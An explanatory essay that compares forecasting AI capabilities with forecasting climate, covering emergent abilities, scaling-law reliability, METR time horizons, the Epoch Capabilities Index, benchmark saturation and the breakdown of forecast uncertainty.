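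Schaeffer and his colleagues found that apparent jumps in arithmetic ability became gradual when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Using more test questions also made the jumps look more gradual, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. They also made networks that classify images appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

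We can roughly apply their argument to GPT-3's addition by treating each answer as three digits that the model gets right independently. Taking cube roots turns the scores of less than 1%, 8% and 80% into less than 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The improvement is then much smoother, although 43% to 93% is still a large gain for one step up in model size.

A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, disputes the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different measure. It also criticises the 2023 paper's finding of few sudden jumps across a large collection of tests, because that paper set a very strict threshold for what counted as a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

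The reply makes emergent abilities less mysterious, but it doesn't necessarily make them predictable. Researchers often identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. To use it in advance, a forecaster has to know which steps the task requires and how success on each will improve. Small errors in the forecast for each step can produce large errors in the forecast for the whole task. If the forecaster expects 93% success on each of ten steps and the result is 95%, the forecast score is 48% and the actual score is 60%. On a task with 100 steps, if the forecaster expects 98% success on each step and the result is 99%, the forecast score is 13% and the actual score is 37%.

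Forecasting a particular ability can still work. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results by extrapolating the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. But the forecast didn't cover the hardest problems, where a sudden improvement would be most surprising.

All-or-nothing scores also measure something users care about. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is of little use to the customer. On long tasks, even a slight improvement per step can make a big practical difference. If a model can't notice and repair its own mistakes, a 99% success rate per step gives it an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and a 99.5% rate raises that to about 138. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. A model that can repair its mistakes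 may manage much longer tasks than these.

### How often do scores follow a predictable curve?

Predicting a test score from the loss requires a stable relationship between them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for one in 46 tasks from another team's 2024 tests of models trained on several collections of text. They found a smooth, predictable improvement in 18 tasks, or 39%. In the other 28, as the loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to follow a clear line, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

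The relationship also depended on seemingly harmless choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on some common text. Switching that common text from ordinary web pages to computer code changed which collection of training text seemed better on a test of answering questions in conversation.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten of the tasks with results from a second team, and found that three had different trends in the two sets of results. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second team's scores had no visible trend only because its models covered too small a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the first team's results, which covered a wider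 range.

The last case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks would look more regular with larger models. The 39% is also the share of curves that had a convenient shape, not the share of forecasts that succeeded. A curve with a sudden rise can sometimes be predicted, and a smooth one can change beyond the range tested. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may solve some of the problems. Still, their result shows that a forecaster should check that a relationship exists for a particular test before relying on it.

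Averages over several tests are easier to predict than individual results. Samir Gadre's team, which trained the models in 2024, had used smaller runs to predict the average error across a selection of the tasks, with good results. Irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out in such an average, as regional differences do in global temperature.

Developers now continue to train models after pretraining, which makes pretraining loss an even less reliable predictor of ability. For example, rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems can raise its scores in those subjects without improving its pretraining loss. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore have very different abilities.

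### Predicting one test from others

Forecasters can skip the loss and predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. Ruan and colleagues (2024) did this with about 100 publicly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a few underlying numbers, representing general abilities, could summarise most of the differences between the models' scores. Families of models differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into these abilities, but the abilities related to other tasks in much the same way for every family.

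Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve when the researchers plotted them against the underlying numbers, and results from small models were enough to predict the rest of the curve. The researchers also used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent carrying out a task over many steps.

This is good evidence that a jump can be predictable even when a plot of scores against compute looks flat. But most forecasters want to predict what future models will do, which is harder. GPT-4's results as an agent could be predicted only after GPT-4 had been built and tested on the simpler tasks. For a model that doesn't exist yet, forecasters must also predict its general abilities. The method could also fail if a developer trains a model heavily for one kind of task, because its scores on other tasks would then be a poor guide.

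### How alike are the two gaps?

The United States without Alaska and Hawaii covers about 1.6% of the Earth's surface, so an extra 1°C of warming there raises the global average by only 0.016°C. Global temperature is therefore a poor guide to how one country departs from the usual pattern, just as average loss is a poor guide to how well a model does arithmetic.

The two fields also use similar methods to predict particular effects from general measures. Pattern scaling multiplies one global number by a factor for each place, and Ruan and colleagues combine a few general numbers in a different way for each task. But Giani and colleagues derived the conditions under which the local factors stay constant, so climate scientists know to distrust those factors when aerosols change or emissions fall quickly. AI researchers have no such derivation, and Lourie and colleagues say the field still needs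 a theory of when performance scales predictably.

Some climate measures also exaggerate gradual change. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve, and a city counts a day as extreme if it is more than three standard deviations above the old average. If the average rises by one standard deviation, such days become about 17 times as common. Climate scientists don't call this emergence, because they already knew to track temperature. AI researchers may not know what to track for a new ability until it appears.

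Physics gives climate scientists another advantage when a forecast is wrong. They can run a model 40 times to see whether chance alone could produce the error, and change the aerosols, ocean temperatures or winds separately to look for the cause. This doesn't guarantee an answer, as the disputes over western Europe and the tropical Pacific show. Models based on the same physics made both a good global projection and those regional errors, because modellers can't solve the equations at every scale. But researchers at least know what conditions a correct explanation must meet, including the conservation of energy and moisture.

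AI forecasters also don't know everything they should be forecasting. Climate scientists may be wrong about rainfall in Kenya, but they know in advance that they have to forecast it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts almost any input, so even its developer may not discover an ability until somebody prompts the model to use it. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any subject they liked.

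## Is there a measure of AI as stable as the temperature record?

No measure of AI is as stable as the temperature record. Scientists have thermometer readings from much of the world since about 1850, and several groups that analyse them find nearly the same warming. AI benchmarks often last only a year or two before the best models get almost everything right. Researchers have built two scales meant to last longer, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both put models in a sensible order, but neither reliably shows how much better one model is than another.

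### The temperature record

Four widely used global temperature records come from NASA, NOAA, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the UK Met Office working with the University of East Anglia. NASA's record starts in 1880 and the others start in 1850.

A simple average of thermometer readings would change whenever a station opened or closed, especially one on a mountain. Researchers therefore compare each station's readings with its own usual temperature. The differences tend to be similar over hundreds of kilometres, because a warm month in a valley is usually a warm month on the mountain above it. They can use this to estimate temperatures between stations, and then average over the whole globe by area.

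How a temperature record handles gaps can affect how much warming it shows. Until 2020 the Met Office record left areas without readings blank. Many of these were in the Arctic, which was warming fastest, so the record showed too little warming. The current version fills most of the gaps. The IPCC said in 2021 that better data and methods had added about 0.1°C to its estimate of warming since 1850–1900.

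Researchers also correct for changes in instruments. If a station's readings suddenly drop relative to its neighbours', it has probably moved or been given a new thermometer, and researchers remove the drop. At sea, sailors used to haul up water in canvas buckets, and it cooled by evaporation before they measured it. Later ships measured water at the engine-room intake, where it was slightly too warm, and buoys now provide most of the readings. Correcting for the buckets raises the early ocean temperatures, so the corrections as a whole reduce the estimated warming since the 19th century.

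| Record | Warming in 2024 compared with 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth | 1.62°C |
| Met Office and University of East Anglia | 1.53°C |
| NASA | 1.47°C |
| NOAA | 1.46°C |

Most of the 0.16°C spread comes from the 19th century, when ships took few readings in the southern oceans. When researchers compare recent years with a recent baseline instead, the records usually agree to within several hundredths of a degree. The groups are not fully independent, because NASA and NOAA share ocean data and many stations. But the physicist Richard Muller founded Berkeley Earth partly because he doubted the other records, and his team found nearly the same warming using far more stations.

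The temperature record still has some errors. In 2024 Sebastian Sippel and colleagues compared land and ocean readings and concluded that the ocean record for 1900 to 1930 was about 0.26°C too cold. The "preindustrial" baseline of 1850–1900 is also a compromise, because people were already burning coal in 1850. The IPCC estimates that the Earth had warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and that period, with a range from 0.1°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming.

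These errors are small enough that researchers can still score an old forecast. Broecker gave his 1975 projection in degrees Celsius, a unit that hasn't changed size since. When researchers find a mistake in the record, they can return to the original readings and recalculate every year. AI researchers often can't do the equivalent, which would be to run old models on a new test, because companies withdraw those models.

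### Why benchmarks don't last

Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Even a much better model could raise the record by only 2.4 percentage points.

Benchmarks are nearly useless for long forecasts. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast AI benchmark scores for 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for the AI of that year.

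Scores can also rise without any improvement in ability. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,000 new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

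The same model can get different scores depending on its instructions, its software tools and how much computing power it is allowed to use on each question. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. A model that answers every question correctly can still score below 100% if the benchmark's answer key contains errors.

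Developers stop reporting results on old benchmarks that no longer separate the best models, so models from different years often have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's answer was to measure the difficulty of tasks in human working time, which has no maximum. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which has four steps.

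1. METR assembles well over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with results that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates.
3. It gives each AI system six attempts at every task, then checks the attempts for cheating.
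4. It fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve has this form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^α

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If h is 4 hours and α is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

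A time horizon of 4 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across 4-hour tasks, not its chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

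The human times also depend on which humans METR tests. Its contractors don't know the code they are working on, so METR likens them to new hires. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, according to Lewis's essay *General capability* (2026).

### What happens when models outgrow the tasks

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it accurately. It had few that were long enough for Claude Opus 4.6, so the interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that for the longest tasks, METR more often had to guess how long a person would take.

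Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon, which shouldn't happen. Lewis reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been about 25% shorter if the model had passed every short task it failed. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The size of the effect shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

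METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. An outside group that depends on the developer's figures can't provide the independent check that Berkeley Earth provided for temperature.

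METR published a larger update on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

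METR can therefore extend its scale, but long tasks may differ in kind from short ones. Cotra argues that one person usually has to debug a program from start to finish, whereas a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If AI agents can divide such projects too, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might manage much longer ones, and its measured horizon would understate its ability. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by the time a large team would need instead. Cotra doubts that every project divides so cleanly, because the people working on the parts still benefit from understanding the whole.

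### Is an hour always the same size?

A time horizon has a familiar unit, but equal steps on the scale may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

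Lewis gives another reason not to treat hours as units of ability. By METR's figures, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon, as METR's graphs often do, avoids this absurd result. But Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, the exponential growth of the horizon reflects how long people take on harder tasks at least as much as it reflects progress in AI.

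The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

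The temperature record has a similar weakness, since its trend is better known than its distance from the preindustrial level. Because AI is improving so fast, an error in the level is less serious than it sounds. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. For temperature, the uncertainty of 0.13°C in the 2025 figure equals about five years of human-caused warming at the current rate. This comparison makes the AI measure look better than it is in one respect, because the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers more than a year of progress.

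### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues took a different approach, which Epoch AI now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They collected existing benchmark results and used models that had taken several tests to connect the tests to each other. For each model and benchmark, they assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

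The simplified example below sets α to 1 and gives the easy test a difficulty of zero.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 50% | 4 |

The old and new models have no test in common, but the middle model took both tests. It scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below that one. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder than the easy test, and the new model is 4 units above the old one. Real scores are less consistent, so a computer finds the values that best fit all of them.

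The scale's units have no natural meaning. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one commonsense test and estimated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later changed the scale, which now puts GPT-5 at 150. The change is harmless, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but because the zero and the units are arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that one model is "10% more capable" than another.

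Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret the numbers. One is to compare a difference in capability with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which many people have experienced. The other is to convert capability into a time horizon, because the two are closely related. On their original scale, one additional unit corresponds to a horizon roughly 40 times as long. The conversion gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, fairly close to METR's figure.

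The distances on the scale depend on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve and applied it to every benchmark, which makes a rise from 50% to 73% the same size as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other curves fit the data about equally well. Many people thought GPT-5 was a smaller advance than GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimated that it was possibly twice as large on this scale. They suggest that the data on early models may be too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. Lewis replies that there may be no true size for either advance.

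The choice of tests also affects the index. Since 2024, researchers have written many benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills that developers have also worked hard to improve. According to Lewis, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of the recent progress on the index could therefore come from changes in the tests, although the same pattern could appear if the index were correct.

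### Can one number describe uneven abilities?

In Epoch AI's results, GPT-6 Astra had an overall index of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for programming.

Ho and colleagues accept that ability isn't really a single number, but reply that one number works surprisingly well. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results, that single number explained on average 81% of the variation in scores.

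Global mean temperature also summarizes an uneven system in a single number, and it can rise while some regions cool. Area is an obvious way to weight the regions, but AI researchers have no equivalent rule for weighting mathematics, programming and medicine, and different weights could change which model ranks first.

Lewis compares AI measurement to the early history of thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, so thermometers made with them disagreed between their fixed points. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that defined temperature without relying on any particular liquid. AI researchers may find a similar theory, but they have no fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

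Researchers can calculate pretraining loss exactly on a fixed collection of text, but companies seldom publish it, and it doesn't reflect what later training adds. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is easy to measure precisely but only weakly related to intelligence.

### Do the tests resemble real work?

METR acknowledges that its original tasks had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check, while many jobs have neither. It found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic test. In its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard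 Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons calculated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, the best model in September should have been able to do 26.7-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

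The gap is probably real, but the 80% standard can exaggerate it. Some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this, whatever their length. A model then has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the model with a 4-hour horizon described earlier, this would cut the 80% horizon from 1 hour to 15 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, a model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. Naam's figures also compare real work with horizons converted from the ECI, not with horizons that METR measured directly.

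### Would revenue or use be better?

Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI's progress. A dollar has a meaning outside any test, revenue has no maximum, and customers soon stop paying for AI that fails at their work. A forecast of revenue in 2035 will also be easy to score, apart from adjusting for inflation.

But revenue measures AI sales, which can change while the models stay the same. Revenue may fall if competition halves prices, for example, and it excludes the use of free models that people run on their own computers. Even current revenue can be uncertain, and the starting figure that the AI Digest survey gave its respondents was probably too low.

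Surveys of use have a similar problem. A company may take years to adopt a model that could already help it, or use a weak one widely because it is cheap. Lewis notes that METR's time horizon rose from about 1 hour to about 5 in 2025 and early 2026, while its studies of programmers' productivity moved only from a loss of about 20% to an uncertain gain of about 20%. Use and revenue are good things to forecast for someone who wants to know how AI will affect the economy. But using them to measure what AI can do is like using storm damage to measure the climate, since damage also rises when people build more houses on the coast.

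For narrower questions, Lewis recommends measuring the outcome people are worried about. Someone asking whether AI is making cyberattacks worse could track the number of attacks and the price of insurance against them. Factors other than AI also affect these figures, but the figures will still be meaningful after today's models and benchmarks are gone.

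## How much of the uncertainty lies in the drivers, the model and chance?

In projections of global temperature, chance is the largest source of uncertainty over the next few years, differences between climate models over the next few decades, and future emissions after about 2050. AI forecasters have no comparable breakdown, but a rough calculation suggests that the drivers, such as spending on chips, become the largest source of uncertainty within about three years. AI companies also keep much of the relevant data secret, so outsiders often can't find out afterwards what the drivers were.

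### Splitting the uncertainty in a warming projection

A warming projection can be wrong for three reasons. People may emit more or less than the scenario assumes, the model may respond too strongly or too weakly to forcing, and internal variability may make the years in question unusually warm or cool. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, estimated how much each contributes to the uncertainty, using 15 CMIP3 models that were each run under the same high, medium and low emissions scenarios.

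They fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 simulated temperature series from 1950 to 2099, and then measured three things:

- Internal variability is the scatter of the simulated temperatures around their own curve.
- Model uncertainty is the spread between the curves of different models under the same scenario.
- Scenario uncertainty is the spread between the average curves for the three scenarios.

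They expressed each as a variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent errors add up, unlike their standard deviations. For example, independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give a standard deviation of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. Each source's share of the uncertainty is its variance divided by the total variance.

In the models, internal variability makes a single year's global temperature depart from the curve by about 0.12°C, and a ten-year average by about 0.05°C. These figures hardly change over the century. Uncertainty from the drivers and the model starts small and grows, so the share due to internal variability falls.

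Emissions matter little at first because carbon dioxide builds up slowly. Suppose its concentration starts at 425 parts per million and rises by 2.5 a year in one scenario and by half as much in another. After ten years the concentrations are 450 and 437.5, and the forcing formula gives a difference of 0.15 watts per square metre. With the IPCC's best estimate of the transient climate response, that amounts to about 0.07°C, which is less than the usual random variation in a single year's temperature.

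Hawkins and Sutton also divided the total uncertainty by the expected warming. This ratio first falls, because the warming grows while internal variability stays the same, and later rises as the scenarios diverge. It is lowest about 40 years ahead for global temperature and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles, where internal variability is larger.

### From one decade ahead to eight

The fitted curve is the weakest part of this method. If a region warms naturally for 20 years, the curve will follow the rise, and the method will count that warming as part of the model's response to greenhouse gases.

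Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, measured how much this matters. They had 16 to 100 runs of each of seven models, enough for the average to show each model's response to forcing without a fitted curve. They then applied the 2009 method to several runs of one model as if each came from a different model, so any model uncertainty it found was false. For global temperature, the false share peaked at about 10% around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, it peaked at between 10% and 50%, depending on the model.

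The 2009 method therefore works well for the globe and less well for small regions. Newer results for global temperature confirm the original order, with internal variability important at first, model uncertainty largest until about mid-century, and scenario uncertainty largest after that.

The table shows the same change for local temperatures. Lehner and colleagues calculated the shares for each location and then averaged them over the globe, so internal variability makes up a larger share of the uncertainty than it would for global temperature.

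| Models | Decade | Internal variability | Model | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5 | 2015–2024 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| CMIP5 | 2045–2054 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| CMIP5 | 2085–2094 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| CMIP6 | 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| CMIP6 | 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| CMIP6 | 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The two generations of models give very different shares for the same decades. One reason is that climate sensitivity varies more among the CMIP6 models. Another is that the CMIP5 scenarios begin after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the CMIP5 scenarios had been diverging for about ten years by the first decade in the table. The shares therefore depend on the choice of models and scenarios as well as on the climate.

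The shares also depend on the place and the variable. Lehner and colleagues found that internal variability still causes more than 70% of the uncertainty in winter rain and snow near Seattle at the end of the century. Even a firm agreement on emissions would not narrow that projection much.

Two limits of the method also matter for AI. First, climate scientists don't assign probabilities to scenarios, so adding an extreme one would raise the share of uncertainty attributed to scenarios even if nobody thought it likely. Second, Hawkins and Sutton measured how much the models disagree, which understates the uncertainty if all the models have the same error.

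### The same three parts for AI

We can write an AI forecast in a similar form:

gain in capability = response × growth in effective compute + chance

Here growth in effective compute is counted in tenfold increases, and the response is the gain in capability from each one.

Spending on chips is one of the drivers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. If two budgets started equal, the one growing fourfold a year would be 2.4 times as large as the one growing threefold after three years, and almost 18 times as large after ten. In the carbon dioxide example, the two concentrations differed by only 3% after ten years, although one was rising twice as fast as the other.

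Better algorithms also raise effective compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Efficiency was therefore growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain experimentally. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. The newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of what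 a leading model might use, and some methods help more at larger scale. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which one design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a large one. If gains depend on scale in this way, algorithms and compute are not independent drivers, and their contributions can't simply be added.

Policy is the third driver. Governments can restrict the sale of chips or the training of large models, and companies can agree to slow down. These are decisions rather than trends, so past data are little help in estimating their probability.

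Chance has several sources. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values give slightly different results, which is why Patel and Han repeated theirs. The measurement is also uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its capabilities index, with an interval from about 152 to 158. Release dates matter too, because the record rises only when a company releases a better model. If the record rises by 10 points a year in three equal steps, the result will be more than 3 points lower if a model comes out a week after the forecast's closing date instead of just before it.

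### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented, though the index points are roughly the same size as those on Epoch AI's scale. Suppose each tenfold rise (one order of magnitude) in effective compute adds 10 points to the index, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and variation due to chance has a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster expects effective compute to rise by one order of magnitude in one year, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and by three orders of magnitude in three years, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

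For the three-year forecast, the expected gain is 10 × 3, or 30 points. Uncertainty about the drivers contributes 10 × 0.9, or 9 points, and uncertainty about the response contributes 2 × 3, or 6 points. Squaring these and the 3 points for chance gives variances of 81, 36 and 9, which add up to 126.

| | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 10 points | 30 points |
| Standard deviation of the forecast | 4.7 points | 11.2 points |
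| Share from the drivers | 41% | 64% |
| Share from the response | 18% | 29% |
| Share from chance | 41% | 7% |

As with the climate, chance matters much less in longer forecasts. But in this example, the drivers tie with chance for the largest share of the uncertainty after only one year. That result depends partly on the example's assumptions, since a forecaster who was surer about spending and algorithms would give the drivers a smaller share. Still, it would be surprising if AI's drivers took decades to matter, because compute and efficiency can multiply within a few years, while the amount of carbon dioxide in the air can't.

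In this calculation, knowing exactly how much effective compute would grow over three years would reduce the variance from 126 to 45 and the standard deviation from 11.2 points to 6.7. Knowing the exact response instead would reduce the standard deviation only to 9.5 points.

The shares are only approximate if the parts affect each other. Companies will probably buy more chips if each tenfold increase in compute brings a large gain, so a strong response and fast growth in compute are likely to occur together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the three-year standard deviation would be 13.4 points, and some of the variance would belong to neither part alone.

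### What do models of AI progress leave open?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train AI capable of this with the algorithms of the time. The comparisons included the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, roughly 10²⁴ operations, and that of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. The median date was about 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

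This method kept the drivers separate from the amount of compute required, so readers could replace Cotra's assumptions about spending with their own. But the compute requirements implied by the two comparisons differ by a factor of 10^17. Training compute growing four to six times a year would take between 20 and 30 years to increase that much. Nobody knew which comparison, if any, was right, so most of the uncertainty was in the model.

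GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates drivers such as investment instead of taking them as given. It resembles the "integrated assessment models" that climate economists use, which join an economy to a simple climate, but it replaces the climate with a simple account of AI progress. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute, and more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The profits from this automation affect further investment. Users can change the settings to see how the results differ. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed path for spending, but it makes errors in the drivers harder to separate from errors in the model. If GATE overestimates what AI can automate, it will also overestimate investment.

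The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from assumed paths for compute and the number of human researchers. It calculates how fast these inputs improve algorithms, then converts effective compute into AI's ability to write code and do research. It also accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the model to estimate how much a change in the drivers would matter. At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the period between fully automated coding and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. With that slowdown, and before counting help from AI itself, the model puts the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their assumptions about the response to the drivers matter at least as much. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated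 coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Forecasters can't yet use these models to break down the uncertainty the way climate researchers have. Hawkins and Sutton could compare 15 climate models because many research groups had run their own models with the same scenarios. AI forecasters have only a few models, and each uses its own assumptions about the drivers. If two of them give different dates, a reader can't easily tell whether the difference comes from assumptions about future spending or about what the spending will achieve.

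A shared set of scenarios would help. In AI, "scenario" usually means a story that includes both the drivers and their results, such as *AI 2027*. A scenario in the climate sense would specify only the drivers, for instance that spending on training doubles each year until 2030, or that governments cap the size of training runs in 2028. Forecasters could then state what they expect under each scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, with different assumptions about investment, strategy and diplomacy. They also think influential models driven by compute should face the same kind of scrutiny as climate models, including tests of how much each assumption matters.

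### Why AI's drivers are harder to observe than carbon dioxide

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and the figures are public. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so no country can hide the total. The effect of aerosols is much less certain.

AI companies, by contrast, rarely publish how much compute they use to train a model. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as the model's price, how fast it answers and how many chips the company owns. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable in the world at the time.

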